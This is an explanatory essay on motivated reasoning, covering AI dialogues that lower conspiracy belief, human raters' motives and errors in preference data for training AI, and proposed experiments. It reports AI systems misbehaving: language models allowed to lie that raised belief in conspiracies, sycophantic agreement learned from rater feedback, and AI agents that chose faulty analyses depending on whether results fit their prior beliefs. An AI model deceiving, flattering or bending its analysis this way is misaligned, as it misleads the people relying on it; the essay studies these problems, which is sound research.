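The contribution of personal tailoring is less clear, because even the single message in *Just the Facts* addressed the participant's own theory. Studies of tailoring to people's characteristics conflict. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites work by Matz and colleagues, who found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive, and a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who found only small effects of personalisation. Both kinds of tailoring differ somewhat from answering the reasons a person has just given.

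### Obliging answers and willing participants

Participants probably didn't lower their ratings just to please the researchers. If they had, the AI should have been nearly as effective without evidence, because it still told them that their theory was false and tried to persuade them. Telling participants about the AI's goal should also have made it easier to please the researchers, but it didn't increase the effect. Some people may still have conceded to a good argument out of politeness, but that would explain the immediate drop better than its persistence for two months.

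Many participants explained afterwards why the AI had or had not persuaded them. Those whose ratings fell mostly credited its facts and logic. These explanations are weaker evidence, since people can misjudge their own reasons, as some students in the cold-water experiment may have done.

Sampling is a harder problem. Participants in Costello and colleagues' 2026 experiments enrolled without knowing that the topic was conspiracy theories, so they had not volunteered to have those beliefs challenged. But the most committed believers may avoid university surveys altogether, or may not think of their beliefs as conspiracy theories when asked to name one. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind*, a Tech Policy Press article by researchers who ran a related study, describes it as overly optimistic to expect one chat to change the minds of people the researchers knew who clung to false beliefs.

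People could also leave during the conversation. In the second 2026 experiment, 5.1% of those assigned to the standard dialogue dropped out, compared with 2.4% of those assigned to the unrelated one. This could reflect avoidance, but the difference is small enough to be chance. When the researchers counted everyone who left as having not changed their belief, the dialogue still reduced belief by 12.5 points more than the unrelated conversation did.

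Dialogues with AI also reduced beliefs with stronger links to identity or loyalty. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report reduced belief in theories with deep religious and ethnic ties. In *Just the Facts*, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the control even among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement from friends and family.

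### Arguments for falsehoods

AI systems can also strengthen false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory and had language models argue for or against it. When the models were allowed to lie, they could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling them to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

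These participants responded to what looked like evidence, whether or not it was true. If someone had no wish to believe a theory but trusts a chatbot's invented facts about it, she has made an honest mistake. A change of mind after a dialogue therefore shows that a person is open to arguments, but not that she can tell good ones from bad.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found a similar problem with political attitudes. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. The AI changed agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for them and could earn cash prizes. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI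 ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

Limiting the AI to human writing speed and message length eliminated its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. The limits cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

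This can be reconciled with *Just the Facts*, where shorter replies did no harm, because those replies still contained about 18 claims, compared with 26 in the standard dialogue. If persuasion depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' analysis, and a fall from 37 claims to 12 reduces it by 4.2 points, then a fall from 26 to 18 should reduce it by only about 1.4 points. The *Just the Facts* experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size.

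Persuasion on policy also faded more than persuasion about conspiracy theories. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting this long is hard to attribute to politeness. The decline could mean that people selectively forgot unwelcome arguments, but ordinary forgetting or exposure to the other side could also explain it. Agreement with a policy depends on values as well as facts, so these results are less direct evidence about false beliefs.

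### Why a change of mind doesn't rule out a motive

The dialogues count strongly against the claim that motives make conspiracy beliefs immovable. Costello and colleagues similarly write that their findings are hard to reconcile with a "strong-form" account of motivated reasoning. Under weaker accounts, people do change their minds when the evidence is good enough. In Kunda's account, people keep a welcome belief only while they can justify it, and an AI that rebuts a believer's own reasons attacks that justification.

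Suppose Theo is 80% sure that the moon landings were faked. His evidence supports only 50%, but he enjoys the theory, and his wish multiplies the odds by four. An AI then gives him evidence that is ten times as likely if the landings were real. His evidence now supports odds of 1 to 10 that the landings were faked, his wish raises them to 4 to 10, and his belief falls to 29%. Someone who started at 80% for honest reasons would also end at 29%, as Little's equivalence result implies. Theo's belief has fallen by 51 percentage points, but his wish is as strong as before, and without it he would now be at 9%.

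The participants in the experiments moved much less than Theo. In the second 2026 experiment, the average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 in the standard dialogue. One person should make that shift after seeing evidence about twice as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. If the AI's arguments deserved more weight than that, people underreacted. The shortfall could come from a motive, but also from conservatism or reasonable doubts about a chatbot. The experiments have no Bayesian benchmark because nobody knows how far the arguments should have moved each person.

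The average also doesn't show how many people were unpersuaded. Of the 1,058 participants in the first 2026 experiment who explained their reaction to the AI, excluding the group that heard no evidence, 45% had not lowered their rating. Some may have been protecting a belief, while others may have found the arguments weak. Participants who remembered earlier counterarguments as unconvincing also changed their minds less, which fits both explanations.

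The importance of a belief to a person is an ambiguous clue to whether the belief is motivated. In the 2024 experiments, the effect was significantly smaller when the theory was more important to participants' worldview, but was still 5.8 points at the highest level of importance. In the second 2026 experiment, it was 9.8 points for very important beliefs and 14.7 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A wish to protect important beliefs would produce this pattern, but people may also have read more about the theories that matter to them, and so may honestly know of more evidence that the AI didn't address. The researchers did not assign importance at random, so the comparison doesn't rule out this second explanation.

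### Assigning a motive before the conversation

None of these experiments gave participants a new reason to want a theory to be true. A new experiment could do this using old, little-known allegations of secret plots, some of which historians have shown to be true and others false. Participants would read a short account of one allegation and say what they found convincing. The researchers would then randomly assign them to earn $10 if the allegation is true, earn $10 if it is false, or have no stake.

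The AI would have to write its reply before participants learned their stake. In an ordinary dialogue, people who want a theory to be true might defend it harder and so get different evidence from the AI, which would make a fair comparison impossible. A single message avoids this problem, and in *Just the Facts* it had about 79% of the dialogue's effect.

Researchers could also find out when the motive affects belief by telling some participants about their stake only after they have read the reply. Suppose everyone starts out 50% confident that the allegation is true, and the reply should lower that to 20%. The table shows what participants might then believe if they profit from the allegation being true.

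| How a wish affects belief | Learned the stake before reading | Learned the stake after reading |
|---|---|---|
| It has no effect | 20% | 20% |
| It makes people take in only 60% of the unwelcome evidence | 30% | 20% |
| It multiplies the final odds by 1.74 | 30% | 30% |

In all three cases, belief falls by at least 20 points, so a researcher who looked only at whether people changed their minds would miss the difference. To stop participants hedging, the researchers would also need to choose at random whether to pay them for the stake or for the accuracy of their report.

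Little and Nunnari's experiment with assigned arguments already used this timing, without an AI. Its results and the lasting bias among Schwardmann and colleagues' debaters suggest that people can respond to good arguments and still lean towards the conclusion that suits them. But a $10 stake or a debating side cannot reproduce years of belonging to a community that shares a theory, so a null result would not rule out stronger motives outside the laboratory.

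Experiments could reach some of the people that volunteer studies miss by letting participants pay to skip the conversation. Before it began, participants would use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure to state how much they would pay to chat about something else for the same length of time. Because the procedure draws the actual price at random, some people who wanted to avoid the argument would still have to hear it. If belief fell by 15 points among willing participants but by only 4 among these reluctant ones, volunteer studies would overstate how easily believers change their minds.

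Reluctance need not be motivated, since a believer might honestly expect to hear the same weak arguments again. The researchers could therefore also ask people how much they would pay to avoid a conversation about a belief they hold just as firmly but don't care about. If people would pay more to avoid discussing the belief they cherish, boredom would be a less plausible explanation.

Finally, researchers could test what people remember. The two-month follow-up in the 2024 study measured belief, and a person can keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it. If the AI's message contained points on both sides, researchers could pay participants a month later to recall them. People who would profit if an allegation were true might remember fewer of the points against it than people who would profit if it were false. The messages would have been written before either group had a stake,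 so a difference in what the AI told them could not explain the gap.

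## Motives and mistakes in human feedback used to train AI

Developers use people's judgments to train AI systems. A rater reads a request and two answers, then picks the answer she thinks is better. Developers use many such choices, called human feedback data, to fit a preference model, a statistical model that predicts which answers people will prefer and gives each answer a score. They then train the AI system to write answers that score highly. If raters often pick the same kind of wrong answer, the system learns to produce it.

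### From choices to scores

Developers commonly turn choices into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *s*(A) and *s*(B) are the scores of the two answers,

P(rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−[*s*(A) − *s*(B)])

The log odds that a rater chooses response A over response B equal the difference in their scores. Raters choose A half the time if the scores are equal, and 73% of the time if A scores one point higher. The preference model estimates the scores from the choices, so if raters choose A 73% of the time, it scores A one point higher.

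Now suppose that a rater called Nadia would like A to be right. Let *q* be the true quality of an answer and *m* the strength of her wish:

log odds of choosing A = *q*(A) − *q*(B) + *m*

An honest error, such as mistaking a longer answer for a better one, adds another term to the same sum. The table lists four ways to reach the same result.

| | Difference in quality | Honest mistake | Wish | Chance of choosing A |
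|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better, and Nadia sees that it is | 1 | 0 | 0 | 73% |
| The answers are equally good, but A is longer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| The answers are equally good, but Nadia wants A to be right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| A is worse, but it is longer and Nadia wants it to be right | −1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |

A thousand more choices would measure the 73% more precisely but wouldn't show what caused it. Comparing A with other answers wouldn't help either. If Nadia's wish adds one point to every answer that agrees with her, a model that includes this point in the scores will predict all her choices well. Her wish then can't be distinguished from the rest of the score, much as Lena's wish to be clever could be indistinguishable from the rest of her prior.

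Raters' opposite wishes can cancel out across a group only if they are balanced. Suppose A and B are equally good, but 80% of raters want A to be right and 20% want B to be right, all with a strength of one point. Raters will choose A 64% of the time, and the preference model will score A 0.57 points higher than B.

### Where wishes and mistakes can enter

Nadia's politics may make her hope that an answer flattering her party is correct. If she wrote the request herself and included an opinion or her own essay, pride gives her a reason to prefer praise. She may also dislike being corrected, even on a point she hardly cares about.

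Pay can create another motive. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study a bonus for raters who do well on "golden questions", which are ordinary-looking comparisons whose right answer is highly certain. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) also analyses contracts that tie pay to a measure of quality. Such bonuses reward care if the checks are sound. But if a rater's pay depends on a reviewer's approval, she does best by guessing what the reviewer likes. She may be fairly sure that response B is better and still choose A because she thinks the reviewer will prefer it, in which case her pay distorts her report without changing her belief.

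Honest mistakes can produce many of the same choices. Nadia may lack the knowledge to spot an error or the time to look for one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters who are tired or struggle to judge the content may fall back on the rule that longer answers are better. A fluent answer can mislead them in the same way.

Raters may not have a real preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of research in which people answered survey questions on which they had no opinion, or formed one on the spot. Raters can also interpret the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.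 A consistency check won't catch most motives, though, because a rater who always sides with her party is consistent.

Even a preference for agreement can be honest. If Nadia is 80% sure of a claim, and two equally well-written answers disagree about it, she should think the one that agrees with her is 80% likely to be right. This makes it hard to find a motive behind sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users when they should not.

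### Do raters prefer answers that agree?

An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), examined whether raters preferred answers that agreed with the user's views, using 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset called HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and the researchers estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. The researchers analysed existing data and did not vary raters' motives.

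Sharma and colleagues also wrote 266 requests in which a user states a misconception. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and a helpful answer that explained the error. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers had not made the mistaken claims themselves and could not look anything up, so missing knowledge explains their errors more easily than pride in their own views does.

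Such errors can grow in training. The researchers had a model write 4,096 answers to each request and kept the one that scored highest on the preference model for Claude 2, an AI assistant. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers agreed with the user's error. A perfect judge choosing from the same kind of pool would have selected such answers about 25% of the time, because no truthful answer was available for those requests.

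More recent data suggest that the preference for agreement is modest and depends on who is rating. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. Crowdworkers chose between answers in HH-RLHF as if they had written the requests, real users voted on answers in Chatbot Arena, and annotators from five countries compared answers in Community Alignment. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

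| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| The user makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| The user makes an invalid claim about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters who prefer agreement with a valid claim are right, so the last row is more revealing. Chatbot Arena's voters, who were the users themselves, showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims, as they would if they wanted to hear that they had behaved well. But the three datasets also differ in their requests, answers and people, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of pride. Like Sharma and colleagues, Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed a pattern without varying a motive.

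### Experiments that vary the answer

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to AI answers that either affirmed their behavior or did not. In one experiment, 804 participants read an answer while imagining they were someone whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. In the other, another 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an affirming or non-affirming AI. Participants in both experiments rated the affirming answers about 9% higher in quality.

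Affirmation raised ratings in the experiments, but they did not vary how much people wanted it. If pride were the main cause, the effect should have been larger for people's own conflicts than for imaginary ones. It wasn't, which suggests that a general liking for supportive answers may be enough to explain the effect. But the comparison is rough because one group read a single answer and the other had a conversation.

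Dislike of correction would also explain the results of Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. About 400 people used one of four randomly assigned versions of an AI assistant, either to discuss policy or to get help with an email. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement. When simulated users repeatedly pressed it to accept wrong answers on a factual test, it was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. Yet participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

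However, the participants discussed questions such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and didn't rate those factual answers. Disagreeing with the assistant on such a question is not a mistake. Some participants may also have disliked the assistant's manner more than its corrections. The study varied how the assistant behaved but did not vary how much people wanted to be right.

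A simple desire for flattery doesn't explain all the evidence either. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated answers to personal and work conflicts, ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings rose as the answers moved from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell once the answers became sycophantic. People may want approval only while it seems sincere, which would fit Kunda's view that people need a plausible justification for a belief they welcome. Or they may honestly think a balanced answer is better.

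### Raters' politics

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. Each participant stated their own position on four of the issues and rated one randomly chosen answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers that argued for one side received about 0.75 from people on that side and less than 0.5 from their opponents. Answers that gave a paragraph to each side received 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal one.

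A preference model trained mostly on one side's ratings would therefore learn to favour that side. But Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues that depend on values, and someone who approves of an argument she agrees with has not necessarily made a mistake. They randomised the answers but only measured people's positions, so the gap could come from loyalty, sincere values or different views about the facts.

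Fact-checking offers a better test of accuracy. *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022) studied Birdwatch, a Twitter program in which volunteers flagged misleading posts and rated one another's notes. According to Martel's (2024) summary, users were more likely to flag posts from the other party and gave higher ratings to fact-checks from their own side.

Many of the flags were nevertheless sound. MIT Sloan reports that when professional fact-checkers examined 57 flagged tweets, at least one of them also found the tweet misleading in 86% of cases. Partisanship may have affected which falsehoods people looked for more than whether they recognised them. The users Allen and colleagues observed chose what to check, so even a user who sincerely expected more falsehoods from the other party would flag that party's tweets more often.

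X (formerly Twitter) has since renamed the program Community Notes. The program counts a note as helpful if people with different viewpoints rate it well. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning users all rated notes written by language models higher than notes written by humans. Raters with different politics can therefore agree about quality, though this study too only measured their politics.

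*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) comes closer to varying a motive, because it compared fact-checking chatbots that shared the participant's politics with chatbots that did not. But sharing a chatbot's politics also gives people an honest reason to trust it. The same problem arises in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where annotators who thought well of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. They may have wanted the AI to be right, or they may have expected it to be.

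No known study has randomly given raters a reason to want one AI answer to be right. Good evidence shows that raters often favour agreement and their own side, but how much of this is motivated remains unknown. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesises that psychological strain will make raters favour unconditional validation, and that this effect will grow the longer they work with distressing material. Testing this directly would require developers' private data on individual raters.

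### AI systems as raters and analysts

Developers also use AI systems to judge answers. These systems have no political party or pay to protect, but they can still favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and wrote grading instructions that either emphasised these values or played them down. A small language model trained using the instructions that emphasised them wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than one trained using the instructions that played them down.

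In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) tested whether AI systems analyse the same data differently when the labels change. He first gave four AI agents pairs of claims and asked which was more likely, then used the Bradley–Terry formula to score how plausible each agent found each claim. All four rated alcohol as a more likely cause of throat cancer than COVID-19 vaccination.

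The agents then analysed artificial data on medicine, election fraud and military forecasting. Each domain had ten versions of the data and three sets of labels, and each agent analysed every combination five times, for 1,800 runs in total. In medicine, the data were 20,000 patient records in which an exposure raised the risk of cancer. The exposure was labelled alcohol, vaccination or "exposure X", but the numbers were the same under each label.

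A sound analysis adjusted for differences between patients that existed before the exposure. Adjusting for later doctor's visits and medication hid part of the harm. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 consistently found harm when the exposure was labelled alcohol, but not when it was labelled vaccination. In the other two domains, the agents similarly leaned towards what they already believed. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception, since its yes-or-no conclusions hardly changed in medicine and forecasting.

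These conclusions don't reveal a motive, because an analyst who follows Bayes' rule should also demand more evidence for a claim she finds unlikely. Yang therefore examined how the agents worked. He created a second set of medical data in which the exposure was harmless but the faulty adjustment made it look harmful. The table shows how often each agent based its final answer on the faulty adjustment.

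| | Real harm, labelled alcohol | Real harm, labelled vaccine | No harm, labelled alcohol | No harm, labelled vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the agents had merely thought that vaccines and alcohol call for different methods, the difference between the labels should have stayed the same in both datasets. It reversed for Gemini and GLM, which used the faulty adjustment more for vaccines when it hid harm and more for alcohol when it falsely showed harm. The agents also tended to keep working longer after a sound analysis gave a result they had thought unlikely.

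Yang calls this evidence of motivated reasoning only suggestive. It comes from records of how the agents worked, and those records are mixed. Claude's final answers did not show the full reversal, GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the faulty adjustment, and the pattern was weaker outside medicine. An honest analyst might also keep checking a surprising result because it may come from a faulty method. The analyst could even infer which method is faulty from its result, just as a reader can reasonably lose trust in a newspaper that reports something unlikely.

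Yang's definition of motivated reasoning is also broad enough to include any selective use of evidence that protects a prior belief, which Kahan would call confirmation bias. The experiment varied how well the labels fitted the agents' beliefs, but gave the agents no reason to want alcohol to be harmful or vaccines to be safe.

Clearer instructions reduced the difference but did not remove it. With the original instructions, GLM-5.2 found harm in 100% of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccine runs. The vaccine figure rose to 28% when the instructions specified the total effect of the exposure, and to 46% when they also stated that the visits and medication came after the exposure. Some of the original gap therefore probably came from uncertainty about the right method, which let the agents' prior beliefs determine their choice.

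## Which designs could be built into the collection of feedback data

A developer decides which answers each rater compares, what the rater knows about them and how the rater is paid. Randomly varying one of these for a small share of comparisons would turn ordinary data collection into an experiment. The designs differ in cost, in what could go wrong, and in whether they assign the motive at random, need a known right answer or work on existing records.

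All of these designs need raters to say separately which answer they like better and which they think is more accurate. Nadia normally says only which answer she prefers, but people sometimes prefer an answer they don't believe. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), people who knew in advance which AI answer was false still often preferred it. Naveed and Fain found that people rated an objective assistant less favourably than the ordinary one, though it was more likely to lower their confidence in their opinions.

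### The same answer under a different label

In a proposed version of the neutral control task, Nadia reads a government minister's expense records and two AI answers about them. The records are invented and show that he broke the rules. Answer A clears him and answer B doesn't. A computer randomly assigns her to read that he belongs to her party, that he belongs to the rival party, or nothing about his party.

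Suppose raters wrongly choose A 35% of the time when he belongs to their party, 26% when he belongs to the rival party, and 30% when they don't know his party. The 9-point gap suggests a motive, and the 30% shows how often people misread the records without knowing his party. If the rate were 30% in all three cases, honest mistakes would be enough to explain it. The records have to be clear enough to settle the question, because otherwise Nadia could reasonably give a politician she trusts the benefit of the doubt. But if nobody can misread them, what raters want to believe can't affect their answers.

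Researchers have already tried swapped labels on pairwise choices. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people which of two passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, better matched a literary style. People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. Paid workers in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) also favoured texts labelled as human, even when the label was wrong.

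Swapping labels shows that a label affects choices, but not why. Haverals and Martin's participants may have wanted the human to win, or may have reasonably expected Queneau, a famous author, to write better. The researchers tested plainer labels without his name only on AI models. Swapping the original labels moved the AI models' choices by 34.3 points, compared with 13.7 for people, so replacing human raters with AI wouldn't remove the problem.

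The same doubt applies to political labels. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, with party names assigned at random. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) reports that adding the Green Party's name made coders 22 percentage points more likely to call a statement favourable to immigration, while the names of the two centrist parties had no effect. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's results suggest that coders used the names to interpret ambiguous statements, which is sensible if Greens usually favour immigration. Comparing coders with opposing loyalties would be useful, because if a label moves all of them in the same direction, they are probably using it as information.

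Items with a known right answer can reveal more. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 505 people to be told that a human, an AI or some combination had written a set of comments, or to be told nothing about who wrote them. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. On a five-point scale, people rated the logic of the flawed comments at 3.35 when the label named a human and 2.40 when there was no label. They rated the sound comments similarly under every label, so a general liking for human authors doesn't explain the result. People who saw a label naming a human, alone or with AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner than the others. They may have checked the arguments less carefully without wanting them to be right.

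### Giving a rater an interest in one answer

Labels rely on loyalties that raters already have. Paying raters according to which answer is right would create a new interest, which a computer could assign at random. Each rater would compare two answers to a factual question that an independent fact-checker has already settled. Before reading the answers, some raters would learn that a 50-cent prize may depend on A being right, and others that it may depend on B. After they choose, a coin toss would decide whether the prize depends on their assigned answer being right or on whether they chose correctly. Because the prize never depends on both, raters would have no reason to hedge. They would also need to know that their choice can't change the fact-checker's verdict.

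If raters with a stake in A choose A more often than raters with a stake in B, the stake is the likely cause. If both groups choose the wrong answer equally often, their errors are honest mistakes or come from motives that the stake didn't affect. When the two groups choose A 54.5% and 45.5% of the time, their log odds of choosing A are 0.18 and −0.18. Answer quality is the same for both groups, so the motive term *m* in Nadia's equation is 0.18.

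The computer should randomly assign a new stake for every comparison. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers the possibility that a rater's judgments shift as her state changes during the work. If she had a stake in agreeable answers all morning and in critical ones all afternoon, the effects of fatigue could be mistaken for the effects of the stake.

Finding no gap would be hard to interpret, because several laboratory experiments with small prizes found no wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues' results suggest that threatening raters with a loss would have more effect, but taking money from them is harder to justify.

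Having raters edit a draft may produce something closer to the pride they feel in their ordinary work. Liu and colleagues mention that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 models could edit the answer they preferred. A developer could instead have the computer choose which of two drafts Nadia edits, then ask her to compare the edited draft with the other one. Raters who edited neither draft would judge the same pair to show whether her edits had improved the draft. But editing makes her think of reasons in the draft's favour, much as arguing a side does. If she prefers her own draft more than the other raters do, she may be proud of it or may honestly know it better. Assigned pay avoids this ambiguity, though it is less like ordinary rating.

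### Revealing the interest early or late

Varying when people learn their stake could also show when a wish affects their judgment. A proposed experiment would give everyone the same two answers and the same page of evidence. One group would learn its stake before reading, another after reading but before choosing, and a third only after submitting its choice, so the stake could not influence that choice.

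If only the first group leans towards the answer that pays, the stake has probably changed how people read the evidence. If the first two groups lean towards it equally, the stake has changed their final judgment or made them report something they don't believe. If all three groups make the same errors at the same rate, the errors are more likely to be honest mistakes, caused for example by a misleading sentence in the evidence. People who learn of their stake after reading may go back and reread the evidence, so the computer should hide it before telling them.

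Developers can also use this design as a remedy, by hiding an interest from raters until the rating is complete. Where they can do this, there is less need to measure the interest's effect. Removing authors' names and the names of AI models takes almost no effort. The remedy works for labels and pay, but not for beliefs a rater already holds, because a developer can't hide those from her.

### Messages about an unknown assistant

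A proposed version of Thaler's design would use two AI assistants, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. Nadia gives her median guess for a figure, such as the number of asylum applications last year. One of them then tells her that the true figure is higher or lower, and she states the probability that the message came from the accurate assistant. If she trusts messages that suit her party more than messages that don't, motivated reasoning is a likely explanation. If she overestimates the accuracy of both kinds equally, she may just be too trusting.

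The design needs numerical questions with known answers, and it doesn't produce ordinary choices between answers that a developer could use for training. It could show which topics bring out motives in a group of raters, but it would screen individuals poorly. Suppose one rater's stated probabilities typically vary by 28 percentage points around her average. With six welcome and six unwelcome messages, the standard error of the difference between her averages for the two kinds would be about 16 points, much larger than the 9-point gap that Thaler found across a large group. A rater who thinks the inaccurate assistant is biased against her party could also show a gap without having any motive.

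### Bonuses on answers that can be checked

An accuracy bonus is the easiest design to add, because developers already mix checkable questions into ordinary work. In a proposed experiment, a computer would randomly set Nadia's bonus for a correct choice at 5 cents or $1. If the larger bonus reduces her errors only on questions where she would welcome the wrong answer, it has probably weakened a motive or discouraged insincere answers. If it reduces errors equally whether the wrong answer is welcome, unwelcome or neutral, carelessness is the simpler explanation. Errors that remain with the larger bonus could be motivated beliefs or honest mistakes, since wishful thinking about threats also persisted despite large bonuses.

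Liu and colleagues select their golden questions with a preference model, then suggest that experts review them. On most of the six datasets they examined, when they took the tenth of comparisons the model was most certain about, it agreed with human raters on more than 90% of them. But if most raters wanted the same wrong answer to be right, a preference model trained on their choices could be very certain of that answer, and raters would earn the bonus for the bias that developers are trying to detect. It is safer to base the answers on independent facts. Questions the model is very certain about may also be too clear for raters' wishes to affect their answers.

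In a test with 90 annotators, Liu and colleagues found that these golden questions separated accurate from inaccurate raters better than instructions such as "Please select the first option". The test had no group without a bonus, so we can't tell whether the bonus made anyone more accurate. Their theory also predicts that raters will reduce their effort until they are only just likely to pass. Adding golden questions would then help slowly, because the variance in who passes would fall roughly in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for *n* questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 would reduce it by a factor of about 2.4.

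Accuracy bonuses make sense only where a rating is evidence about some fact. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) gives an example from work at DeepMind, where raters judged whether an answer broke a rule such as "Do not offer financial advice". For comparisons that nobody can check, *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes rewarding and penalising raters according to how their choices relate to other people's. In their model, honest reporting is a rater's best strategy if the others also report honestly. But because this rewards sincerity, raters who sincerely share a motivated belief could all earn the bonus.

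### Paying to see or skip a fact-check

In another proposal, Nadia chooses between two answers. Before confirming her choice, she uses the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure to state how much she would pay to see or to skip a fact-check. If she is 70% sure of her choice and a correct one earns $1, a reliable fact-check would raise her expected earnings by 30 cents. If she would pay 10 cents to skip it, dread, effort and her other reasons for avoiding it must together lower its value to her by at least 40 cents.

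The main difficulty is that checking takes effort. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that participants seldom checked the sources behind AI answers. Rates were highest with ChatGPT, where participants hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended mostly on their general tendency to check, and people who trusted chatbots more checked less. Most people who skip a check are therefore probably not protecting a belief.

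Nadia should also say how much she would pay to skip a check on a neutral question whose answer she is equally sure of, and skipping should take as long as reading the check. If she paid to skip only when she cared about the answer, that would suggest a motive to avoid the check. Paying similar amounts in both cases would suggest a general dislike of checking, and skipping only when it costs nothing would suggest indifference. Assigned authorship would suit this design better than assigned pay, because with assigned pay, receiving the prize would soon reveal which answer was right. Even a clear motive to avoid the check wouldn't prove that her current belief was biased, and few raters may be willing to pay at all.

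### Asking again later

The last proposal would test whether raters forget unwelcome corrections. Nadia has a stake in A, and another rater has a stake in B. Both read a fact-check that finds A wrong, and both choose B. A month later, before anyone receives the prize, they compare the answers again and try to recall what the fact-check found. If raters with a stake in A forget the finding more often and return to A, a motive is likely. If both groups forget it equally often, ordinary forgetting is enough to explain the result. People who forget may also guess the finding that suits them, so another group should see the fact-check again just before answering.

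Preferences can change over a few days even without a correction. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time, or 59% when their original preference was slight. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time, and their new scores correlated with their old ones at only 0.58 and 0.42. More descriptive questions may produce steadier judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, and their ratings never changed by more than one point on a five-point scale, even when the order of the answers was reversed.

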